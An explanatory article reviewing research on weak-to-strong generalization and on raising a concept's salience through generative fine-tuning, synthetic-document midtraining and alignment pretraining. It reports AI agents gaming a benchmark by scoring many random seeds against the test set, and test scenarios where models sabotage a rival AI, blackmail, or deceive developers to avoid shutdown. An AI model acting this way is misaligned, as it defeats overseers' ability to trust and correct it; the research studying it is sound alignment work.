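# Raising the Salience of Intended Concepts Before Training on Weak Labels

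## Weak labels and the salience of a concept

Weak labels are training labels from a source that makes mistakes, such as a small model, a set of simple rules or a person in a hurry. They are cheap, but AI safety researchers also study them because nobody may be able to supply better labels for some tasks. A person judging whether a million lines of unfamiliar code are safe to run will sometimes be wrong, and a model trained on those judgments may learn the errors too.

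Pretraining may make weak labels more useful. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in doing so it learns grammar, facts and a good deal about what people consider true, polite or dangerous. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that adapts the pretrained model to a particular job, often with labelled examples, such as a film review labelled "positive" or an answer labelled "correct". If the pretrained model already represents the concept behind the labels, the labels only need to indicate which concept is intended, and they might do so even if many of them are wrong.

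Whether a model trained on weak labels learns to use the intended concept may depend on how salient that concept already is. Salience is how readily a model uses a concept it already represents. Several methods are designed to raise the intended concept's salience before or during training.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

In December 2023 a team at OpenAI found a way to study the problem with the models of the day. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the place of the fallible person and a large one in the place of the system that the person has to supervise. For a typical language task the procedure runs as follows:

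1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of the dataset. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the weak supervisor label the other half. Its predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This model is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its test score is the strong ceiling.

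Step 4 would be impossible in the situation the experiment simulates, because it uses labels that nobody would have. It shows how much the student could have achieved.

Burns and colleagues summarise each run with a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

In an invented example, the weak supervisor gets 65% of the test questions right and the strong ceiling is 75%, so the gap is ten points. A student that scores 66% has closed one of those points, so its PGR is (66 − 65) / (75 − 65) = 10%. The PGR would be 100% for a student that scored 75%, zero for one that copied the supervisor exactly, and negative for one that did worse than the supervisor.

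PGR is unstable when the gap in its denominator is small. If the ceiling had been 67%, the same one-point gain would have counted as 50%. PGR also depends on the ceiling, so a method that makes the large model better at the task in general can raise the student's accuracy without changing PGR.

The 2023 results came from "naive" fine-tuning on the weak labels, using models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, including tests of ethics, common sense and sentiment, PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. But the median was only about 25% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, the pairing most like humans supervising superhuman systems. On chess puzzles, PGR could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with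 the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew.

The results were weakest in reward modelling, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when the two models were fairly close in size. A reward model predicts which of several answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The weak results matter because human judgement enters the training of most chatbots through the reward model.

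Those models are old now, but the basic effect also appears in newer ones. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found consistent gains over the weak supervisor on 21 language datasets with the open models Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes the gap between training on weak labels and training on correct labels as persistent. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of preferred chat replies and reached a PGR of at most 23%. A team of nine AI agents then reached 97% in five days.

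The agents could score as many attempts as they liked against the test set, and some exploited this, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. Their top method still carried over to separate maths and coding datasets. Another of their methods had reached 78% on the chat data. When Wen and colleagues tried it on a larger Anthropic model with production data, it added only half a point of accuracy, which is within the noise. A small pair of models can close nearly the whole gap on one preference dataset, but it is still unclear how far that carries to other models.

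### The concept or the mistakes

Suppose a weak supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative but is bad at recognising sarcasm, so it marks "Oh wonderful, another three-hour sequel" as positive. A student trained on its labels could learn to recognise whether the reviewer liked the film, which is the intended concept, or whether the review contains cheerful words. The presence of cheerful words is a competing feature, a property of the inputs that a model may learn instead of the concept. On the sarcastic reviews, it fits the labels better than the concept does.

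A student that learns the concept and one that learns to predict the supervisor give the same answers wherever the supervisor is right, but where the supervisor is wrong, training rewards predicting its answer. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fitted its weak labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor, and PGR would be zero. A PGR above zero therefore depends on the student failing to fit some of the labels it trains on.

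Students copy their supervisors' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than this, which can only happen if the two share errors.

Another sign is that, in reward modelling with a large gap between the two models, the student's accuracy on correct labels often rose at first and then started to drop well before the first pass through the data was complete. Stopping training at the best moment added around 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Finding that moment requires correct labels, so Burns and colleagues treat this early stopping as a diagnosis of the problem rather than a method.

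How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends heavily on their pattern. Burns and colleagues built several sets of weak labels with the same accuracy but different patterns of error. When they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, students picked up the errors quickly. In an extreme version, they added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's answer as an opinion, so copying it took no skill. Average PGR fell from around 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%.

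More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to fit them. I think Burns and colleagues are right to be cautious about this result, which should be treated as a finding about small-model errors in particular.

[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled and in the first person. It should read: "Burns and colleagues are cautious about this result."]

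Pretraining on human writing gives a large model a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, including their errors, but does not prepare it to reproduce a small model's errors. With human supervisors, "what a person would answer" could therefore be a very salient competing feature.

### What salience might mean

Training changes a model in small steps, each of which improves its fit to the labels. If the intended concept is already readily available to the model, and reproducing the supervisor's mistakes would require learning something new, the model should learn the concept early and the mistakes later or never. If the mistakes follow a feature that is more readily available than the concept, the order reverses. On this account, the outcome depends on how salient the concept is relative to its competitors.

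Some older work on image recognition is consistent with this. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a 2020 finding by Hermann and Lampinen that, when two features were equally predictive, networks tended to represent the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, formalize the idea in a simplified reward model. Inputs are vectors with d coordinates, and the reward for a given task depends on only one direction. Pretraining has narrowed that direction to a subspace of s dimensions without identifying it, which reasonably approximates a concept that a model represents but does not yet readily use. They prove that training on the weak model's outputs turns a constant fraction of the relevant neurons towards the right direction, in a number of steps that grows roughly as s^(3/2).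 Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 1,000 steps for s = 100, regardless of d. The proof assumes that nearly all training inputs already lie in the right subspace, and it does not guarantee an error below the weak model's own. It therefore explains how weak labels could bring out a concept quickly, but leaves open how a student overcomes its supervisor's mistakes.

Salience has no agreed definition for real language models. Burns and colleagues list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" as an open question. There are three obvious candidate measures.

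**Ease of prompting.** If a model does the task well when simply asked, the concept is presumably salient. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a prompt with five worked examples did poorly for most model sizes but came close to fine-tuning for the largest. However, similar questions may have appeared in the pretraining text, which would inflate the prompt's results.

Burns and colleagues suggest the success of a linear probe as one possible measure of a concept's salience. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. They report that training on weak labels makes the correct answers easier for a probe to recover. But a probe can find information that the model makes little use of.

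A salient concept should take few examples to learn, so speed of learning is one possible measure of salience. Burns and colleagues do not propose this measure, though their experiment with the longest prompts comes close to it. A related formal measure is description length, roughly the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the model's activations, which is small when a probe learns the feature quickly. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) uses the ratio of a spurious feature's description length to a target feature's. Across six versions of a sentiment task, the ratio ranged from 0.19, where the spurious feature was much easier to extract, to 5.64, where the target feature was. This kind of ratio suits the question well because it compares the concept with a specific competitor before the main training starts.

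These measures may not agree, and researchers often use none of them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting true answers out of a model without correct labels for the task itself in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They took pairs of solutions to maths problems and gave one randomly chosen solution in each pair an irrelevant feature. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, most methods lost over ten points of accuracy. Accuracy mostly fell by less than five points when the feature was extra punctuation, and by less than two when it was a change of tense.

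Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that the character's agreement is the more salient feature. That is plausible, but they infer salience from the outcome. If "salient" just means "whichever feature won", salience can't explain why that feature won. They also didn't test weak-to-strong training, so applying their results to weak labels is a further guess.

### Ways to raise salience, and two disputes

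Four kinds of intervention are meant to make the intended concept more salient. Generative fine-tuning trains the model to predict text from the task, without labels, and Burns and colleagues found that it helped in reward modelling. A second kind is a variant of this that trains on documents explicitly describing the intended behaviour. Framing adds a description of the task, or instructions on how to treat the labels, to the prompt. Steering adds or removes a concept direction, a vector in the activations that tracks the concept, while the model runs or trains.

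Researchers can disagree about whether any resulting gains come from salience. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups existing explanations of why students outperform their supervisors under greater capacity, stronger regularisation (constraints that keep a model from fitting every label) and early stopping. None of these explanations requires salience. An intervention might work through one of these mechanisms, or it might make the model generally better at the task, in which case the ceiling should rise too.

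The explanations may also overlap. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. A salient concept could be one reason the mistakes are hard to fit. To attribute a gain to salience, an experimenter would have to measure salience separately from the gain, show that the intervention raised it, and show that the gain was larger in students where salience rose more.

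The other dispute is whether someone must know the concept in advance. To write a document about the intended behaviour, an author must be able to say what that behaviour is. This requirement may be easy to meet in a field like code security, where people can explain what a vulnerability is but still miss most of the vulnerabilities in a large program. It is hard to meet when the supervisors don't know how their labels are wrong or can't put the concept into words. Generative fine-tuning on task text seems to require less, although someone still has to choose the text.

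## The case for training first on unlabelled task text

Generative fine-tuning requires very little from the people who supply the weak labels. They already have the text of the examples to be labelled, and a developer can train the model to predict that text before training it on the labels. Label errors can't affect this stage because it uses no labels.

Training on unlabelled task text may be enough to make the intended concept prominent, because a model that predicts text well has to keep track of whatever shapes it. Halfway through a film review, for example, the next words depend heavily on whether the reviewer liked the film. Training on thousands of reviews should therefore make that distinction more prominent in the model, even if none of them are labelled as positive or negative. The weak labels then only need to indicate which of several prominent concepts is intended, and nobody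 has to describe the concept in words.

### From film reviews to the sentiment unit

The idea is older than today's language models. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, trained recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, to judge whether IMDB film reviews were positive. A network trained only on labelled reviews got 13.50% of the test reviews wrong. One that first learned to reproduce whole reviews, without labels, got 7.24% wrong, and learning to predict the next word first worked nearly as well. The improvement depended on doing the unlabelled training first. When Dai and Le trained a network on both tasks at the same time, its error was 14.70%, worse than with labels alone.

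The amount of text mattered too. On a smaller set of one-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, training first on only the dataset's own text made no difference. When Dai and Le added 7.9 million Amazon film reviews to that first stage, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 83.3%.

These networks started from random weights, so the first stage had to teach them English as well as anything about sentiment. Dai and Le say this stage helped largely by making later training more stable, which is different from making a concept more salient.

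Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, spent a month training a network of this kind to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews, one character at a time. They found that a single one of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, while a classifier that could use all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text made the reviews positive or negative to match, so the network was using the information stored in the unit.

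A linear classifier on the network's activations also learned sentiment from few labels. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, it needed only a dozen labelled examples to match some earlier systems trained on the full dataset. Sentiment was therefore highly salient in this network by two of the candidate measures, the success of a linear probe and speed of learning.

Burns and colleagues cite this result as an example of how fine-tuning a language model on reviews makes sentiment salient. It is slightly weaker evidence than that suggests, because Radford and colleagues trained their network from scratch. They showed that predicting reviews can produce a salient representation of sentiment, but not that it can make sentiment more salient in an existing general model. The choice of text also appears to matter, since the network did poorly at judging how closely related two picture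 captions were, a task far from product reviews.

### The reward modelling experiment

Burns and colleagues tried the idea on reward modelling, where naive training on weak labels had worked worst. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size had helped on chess puzzles but made no difference on reward modelling.

Their data came from the training of ChatGPT. Each item contains a conversation that ends with a message from the user, at least two candidate replies, and a person's judgement of which reply is better. They followed the usual weak-to-strong procedure, with the human judgements as the correct labels, but prepared the large model differently:

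1. Take the strong student, a pretrained model without any chat training, and fine-tune it to predict the text of every conversation and reply. Include the replies that people ranked worst, and ignore the preferences.
2. Replace the student's last layer, which predicts words, with one that gives each reply a single score.
3. Train the student on the weak labels.
4. Give the strong ceiling model the same generative fine-tuning before it trains on human preferences.

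Each reward model turns the scores of two replies into a probability:

P(second reply is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₂ − s₁))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a second reply that scores one point higher gives about 73%. The weak labels are the supervisor's probabilities, calculated this way, and training pushes the student's probabilities towards them.

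Including the worst replies in step 1 is important because a student that read only the replies people liked could learn from the selection what people prefer, which would amount to giving it labels. When good and bad replies are mixed, the student should not be able to tell from the text which is which, although Burns and colleagues note that some replies may have come from humans or stronger models, which could still leak information.

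They report that generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20%, apparently meaning percentage points, from roughly 10%. When they also used the true labels to choose when to stop training, PGR reached about 30 to 40%, which is competitive with their results on the language tasks and chess puzzles. That higher figure is out of reach for a real user, who would not have the true labels. But the two gains add up, which suggests that generative fine-tuning does more than delay the moment when the student starts to copy mistakes. If that were its only effect, stopping at the right moment should have made it mostly redundant.

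In the main experiment, only the large models received the extra step. In another version, Burns and colleagues also gave it to the weak supervisors, and the step still improved PGR. This comparison is more realistic because a supervisor who has the task text could use it too.

The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. First, the experiment used a single private dataset. Burns and colleagues suggest that the step could also apply to all their language tasks and chess puzzles, but they did not try it there. Second, they mention that developers normally start a reward model from a model that has already trained on examples of good replies. The naive students started from a plain pretrained model, so ordinary training may already provide some of the improvement.

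### The adjusted ceiling

The earlier invented example, where PGR was 10%, shows why both the student and the ceiling model need the extra training. Suppose generative fine-tuning raises the student from 66% to 68%, and also raises the ceiling, the large model trained on correct labels, from 75% to 76%.

| | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generative fine-tuning | 65% | 66% | 75% | 10% |
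| With it, measured against the old ceiling | 65% | 68% | 75% | 30% |
| With it, measured against the new ceiling | 65% | 68% | 76% | 27% |

The last row gives the correct figure, (68 − 65) / (76 − 65) = 3/11, or 27%. The old ceiling is lower than what the large model can now achieve, so using it overstates the student's result.

The adjustment also helps to test whether the model has only become better at judging replies. If so, we might expect the student to keep closing a tenth of the gap and score 65 + 1.1 = 66.1%. In the example it scores 68%, so weak labels have become more effective relative to correct ones. Burns and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where PGR rose even with the higher ceiling. Greater salience would explain it, but so might other things, such as possible leakage from stronger models.

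### Text classifiers with noisy labels

In *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea on labels with random errors and labels from simple rules, rather than labels from small models. They took BERT, an early language model trained mainly to fill in missing words, and continued that training on the task's own text before introducing the labels.

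The weak labels for AG-News, a set of English news articles on four topics, and for IMDB are correct labels with a chosen share changed at random. A model can still learn when 70% of the AG-News labels are wrong, because the wrong labels are spread over three topics and the correct label is still the most common. Articles about sport, for instance, have the label "sport" 30% of the time and each of the other labels about 23% of the time.

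The other two datasets consist of news headlines in Yorùbá and Hausa, two widely spoken African languages, and their labels come from word lists and rules. One rule uses a list of African countries and their capitals to identify headlines on the topic "Africa".

| Dataset | Share and source of wrong labels | Accuracy without task text | Gain from task text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 70%, random | 85.49% | 2.13 points |
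| IMDB | 45%, random | 80.12% | 4.54 points |
| Yorùbá | 33%, rules | 64.72% | 4.86 points |
| Hausa | 50%, rules | 46.97% | 0.85 points |

On the first three datasets, training first on task text helped more than any of four methods designed for wrong labels, even though one of those methods had access to the true pattern of errors. The Hausa gain is doubtful because the paper's more detailed results show 46.39% before the extra step and 46.44% after it, a difference of only 0.05 percentage points.

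Results with correct labels serve as a rough equivalent of the adjusted ceiling. On IMDB, the extra step raised accuracy by less than one point when all the labels were correct, from 93.98% to 94.86%, and by almost five points when 40% were wrong, from 85.88% to 90.81%. It therefore halved the accuracy lost to wrong labels, from about eight points to about four. On AG-News with 70% of labels wrong, the loss fell less, from 8.9 points to 7.2.

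#### The role of early stopping

All the gains in the table come from models that stopped training early. When Zhu and colleagues let BERT train until it had fitted its labels, training first on the unlabelled task text lowered accuracy on AG-News from 43.78% to 36.56% at 70% noise, and from 61.61% to 54.84% at 60%. Random errors follow no pattern, so a model can fit them only by memorising individual articles. Training on the articles first may make them easier to memorise.

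This counts against the idea that a salient concept protects a model from its labels' mistakes. The protection seems temporary, at least when the errors are random and training goes on for long enough. But with the rule-made labels on the Yorùbá headlines, the extra step raised accuracy from 63.88% to 66.78% even without early stopping.

The value of the main results depends on how Zhu and colleagues decided when to stop training. If they used correct labels, their gains would be as unobtainable in practice as the 30 to 40% PGR in reward modelling. They do not explain the choice in that paper, but they do in a companion paper with nearly all the same baseline figures. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) set aside some of the examples with noisy labels and chose the stopping point at which the model agreed best with those labels. If they did the same in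 both papers, which seems likely, the method needed no correct labels. They found that using correct labels to choose the stopping point would have improved accuracy by only about one or two points in the settings shown in the table.

Noisy held-out labels work well for deciding when to stop training if their errors are random. A model cannot predict which of the labels are wrong, so its agreement with them should peak at about the same time as its true accuracy. If the errors follow a pattern, a model that learns the pattern will also agree better with the held-out labels, and training will continue for too long. Burns and colleagues used weak labels to decide when to stop training on their language tasks, and found that using true labels instead would have added 10 percentage points of PGR.

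#### Random errors and rule-made errors

Errors with a pattern are also more harmful. In the companion paper, changing 70% of the AG-News labels at random lowered BERT's accuracy by only about 10 points. On the Hausa headlines, where the rules got about half the labels wrong, accuracy was 46.97%, compared with 83.55% for a model trained on correct labels. Zhu and colleagues checked how well BERT fitted its correct and incorrect labels when training stopped. With random errors, it fitted the correct labels much better, and a simple cut-off could reliably separate the two groups. With rule-made errors, the groups overlapped far more, so BERT was learning the incorrect labels at a similar rate to the correct ones.

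The mistakes of a small model or a hurried person look more like the rules' mistakes than like random ones, so the Yorùbá and Hausa results are the most relevant of the four. They conflict, possibly because the Hausa labels are misleading about the topics. Most of the headlines that the rules labelled "Nigeria" belong to other topics, and the rules labelled many headlines of all kinds "world". Reading more headlines could help a model separate politics from health, but the model can't learn what "Nigeria" is supposed to mean this way when most of the examples are wrong. Weak labels still have to identify the concept, and below some level of quality they may fail to do so however salient the concept is.

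### The same idea with images

The largest gains come from image recognition. In *Pre-Train To Gain* (2025, revised 2026), Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth of the University of Waterloo trained networks on a task's images without labels, then on noisy labels for the same images. In the main version of the first stage, the network learns to produce similar activations for two altered copies of one picture, which might differ in cropping, colour or blur, and different activations for different pictures. This stage is not generative, but like generative fine-tuning, it uses only the task's inputs.

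On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they replaced up to 80% of the labels at random:

| Wrong labels | Random starting weights | ImageNet weights | Task images first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.27% | 89.43% | 88.63% |
| 40% | 73.00% | 81.88% | 82.76% |
| 60% | 59.50% | 74.02% | 77.50% |
| 80% | 27.28% | 33.67% | 57.16% |

The rise from 27.28% to 57.16% at 80% noise is large, but the baseline started from random weights, unlike a pretrained language model. A fairer baseline is the network that started from ImageNet weights, which were trained on a large general collection of photographs. It reached 33.67%, so training on the task's own images still has a large advantage.

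In the ImageNet column, the advantage of training first on task images grows with the share of wrong labels. ImageNet weights were slightly better when the labels were correct, but task images were about one point ahead with 40% of labels wrong, three and a half points with 60%, and more than 23 points with 80%. We would expect this pattern if the first stage mainly reduces the model's dependence on its labels.

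Szczeinca and colleagues also plotted the networks' activations before any training on labels. Pictures of the same class already formed clusters in the networks that had trained on the task's images, but not in those with ImageNet weights. These plots are close to a direct observation of salience before training on labels, which most of the language experiments lack.

In a longer run on a related dataset with 100 classes, networks that had first trained on the task's images were also slower to overfit wrong labels than networks that started from scratch. On AG-News, however, BERT overfit faster after the extra training. The baselines may explain the difference, because even BERT without the extra training had already been pretrained extensively.

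The first stage helped less when the label errors came from human annotators, adding about 4 to 6 points. On CIFAR-10 with around 40% of labels wrong, it added 6 points with human errors and almost 10 with random ones, although the first stage was also shorter in the human case.

Having too few images was also a problem. On a task of marking the outlines of objects, with only about 1,500 training images, ImageNet weights did much better than training on the task's images alone. Starting from ImageNet weights and then training on the task's images did best. This combination most closely matches generative fine-tuning, which adds task text to general pretraining instead of replacing it.

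### Newer language models

No one seems to have published a replication of the reward modelling experiment in current language models. The nearest parallel is *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models in two stages. In the first, a Llama model with 3 or 8 billion parameters learned to write two different replies to the same prompt, with no indication of which was better. In the second, it read a prompt with two replies and learned from labelled preferences to answer "A" or "B" for the better one.

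As a baseline, they also trained reward models on the same preferences with the same label adjustment, but without the first stage. On RewardBench, a test that uses different data from the training set, the first stage raised average accuracy from 80.7% to 85.1% for the larger model and from 79.0% to 83.6% for the smaller one. Both models had already gone through chat training, so a further generative step can help even a model that has already seen many replies.

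Wang and colleagues also tested how closely the unlabelled text has to match the task. The task was to judge summaries, with 5,000 labelled comparisons. A reward model that trained only on those comparisons was right 56.5% of the time, not far above chance. A first stage on 100,000 pairs of replies raised this by different amounts depending on what the replies were:

- 67.4% when they had filtered out everything related to summaries
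- 71.6% when the replies were a general mixture that included some summaries
- 74.7% when all of the replies were summaries

Text from the task itself worked best, but about 11 of the 18 points came from text unrelated to summaries. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice in modelling pairs of replies, rather than from making the qualities of a good summary more salient.

These experiments did not use labels from a weak supervisor, so in the terms of the weak-to-strong experiment, Wang and colleagues measured a rise in the strong ceiling, not in PGR. Their results make it more plausible that the generative step helps modern models, but do not show whether it helps a student ignore its supervisor's mistakes.

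Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained modern reward models on weak labels, using Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters as supervisors and models with 8 billion as students. They compared several training methods but not generative fine-tuning, so their results don't show how it affects PGR. They also found a problem that any replication would have to address.

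They tested each student on the dataset it had trained on and on others meant to capture the same broad quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Students that did well on their own dataset often did not do well on the others. A Qwen student trained on a safety dataset had a PGR of 1537.5% on that dataset, largely because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was tiny. On a different harmlessness dataset, from Anthropic, Le and colleagues report negative transfer for the same method.

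Burns and colleagues measured PGR on held-out comparisons from the same data mixture that supplied the text for generative fine-tuning. That text contains the differences between good and bad replies, but also quirks of the dataset, such as the typical length and style of its replies. Training a model to predict the text could make both more salient, and only the differences in quality would help on other data.

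The most successful method in Le and colleagues' tests adds a penalty when the student's activations drift too far from those of the original pretrained model. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Generative fine-tuning moves a model away from its original state before it trains on any labels, so the two methods might conflict. However, Wang and colleagues' reward models did better on a test with unfamiliar data after a generative first stage that used a broad collection of replies. Varied text may help a student learn a preference that transfers, where text from one narrow dataset would not.

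## The case for training first on documents that describe the intended behaviour

Task text makes many properties of the inputs prominent, including some that nobody wants the model to learn. A developer who knows which property the labels should teach can first train the model on documents that describe it. For the film reviews, these might be annotator guidelines, articles about irony and discussions of particular reviews, all making clear that sarcastic praise counts as negative.

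Unlike task text, such documents need an author who can already state the concept, but they can settle questions that the labels leave open.

### What examples leave open

A set of examples usually fits more than one rule. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a training set that fits two. Their models assign crews to voyages in an invented shipping world. One rule is to choose the cheapest crew. The other is a charter that ignores cost, excludes unqualified crews and then favours those with the fewest voyages that year. Both rules pick the same crew in all 8,192 examples.

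Some models first trained on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on the same examples, and Baines and colleagues tested them on cases where the two rules disagree. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the profit documents. The documents therefore determined which rule the model learned from the examples.

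Examples can also fall short even when they are correct and closely match the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from acting unethically in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could sabotage a rival AI to advance its own goal. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) likewise reports that training on the reason for a behaviour improves generalization. Reasons within examples differ from separate documents, but both give the model information that a bare answer lacks.

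### How developers make the documents

Developers usually add the documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage known as midtraining. A typical procedure is:

1. Write a short specification of the concept, rule or value.
2. Ask a language model to plan a varied set of documents, such as memos, news articles and forum posts, for different audiences.
3. Ask a language model to write each document, then to criticise and rewrite it.
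4. Mix the documents with ordinary pretraining text, often half and half, and train the model to predict all of it.
5. Fine-tune the model on examples of the task.

One of the charter documents is a post by a fictional auditor who explains why a dispatcher must not consider a crew's distance from the quay. The charter documents never mention the profit rule in order to reject it. This is probably wise, since models can fail to learn negations in their training data.

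About half of the documents work through specific cases, and these seem to matter. Two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew did not affect the answer in any fine-tuning example. After fine-tuning on examples that followed the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had first been trained on the charter documents and 19% of the time if it had not. The benefit shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for those rules with general descriptions. This makes the method harder to use with weak labels, because writing correct worked cases requires knowing the right answers to some hard examples.

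Writing good documents is also difficult. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes how a Google DeepMind team spent many weeks trying to give Gemini 3 Flash certain positive traits this way before it worked. In many early documents, a character criticised Gemini and then realised that Gemini had been right, which the team thinks sent a muddled signal. The team also suspects that if every document shows a situation that calls for a trait, the model learns to display the trait all the time. Their early models could list the traits but did not yet reliably show them in conversation.

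*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents can accidentally link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other.

### Alignment pretraining

In the largest controlled test of such documents, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text at each stage, or 5.5 billion tokens overall. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Two more models had no added documents, and for one of these they also filtered out most of the existing text about AI.

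They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being shut down. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but none were written for the other 1,503. Before any fine-tuning, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
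|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% may reflect guessing as much as misalignment. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain by guessing, and the similar fall on the other questions means the model had not just memorised answers to the situations in its documents.

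Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. With a prompt that cast the model as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model with no added documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. The gap was still 25 points, down from 36 before the further training.

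Most of the benefit didn't require new pretraining. After the later fine-tuning, models that had read the good documents throughout training scored 13.2%, and models that had read 500 million tokens of them only at the very end scored 15.2%. The documents also lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

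Classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion worked much less well than documents about situations like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories about admirable AI systems, which they combined with documents about the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe Claude's character. This combination cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so a close match to the test isn't always necessary.

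#### Documents about bad behaviour

After the later fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model with no added documents. OpenAI found something similar in March 2026 using the same kind of documents on a larger model, comparable to its reasoning model o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training on 340 million tokens about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks.

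On the questions from Tice and colleagues, models trained on the good documents still scored best and those trained on the bad ones scored worst, though the differences were smaller. On most of the ordinary chat tests, the two groups scored about the same, and as well as or better than a model trained on neither kind of document. On tests where the model had to use tools on its own, average scores did not differ significantly.

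OpenAI hypothesises that both kinds of document made alignment more salient to the model, so that it later learned good behaviour more efficiently. If so, the documents may only need to draw attention to the relevant question, without stating the right answer. But the later training included no safety training, so it is unclear what would have taught the model to prefer the good behaviour.

### Documents compared with questions and answers

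A developer who can state a concept could also turn it into questions and answers instead of documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared the two formats as ways to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate towards animals. They generated their documents from a template that combined 50 institutions, 40 subject areas and 8 document types. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions and AI assistants naturally have, without ever telling the model to care about animals. The question-and-answer pairs showed an assistant giving compassionate answers about randomly chosen animals.

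They trained one model on about 2,500 documents and another on a similar number of pairs, then gave both ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the models scored as follows:

| Later instruction examples | Documents first | Question-and-answer pairs first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

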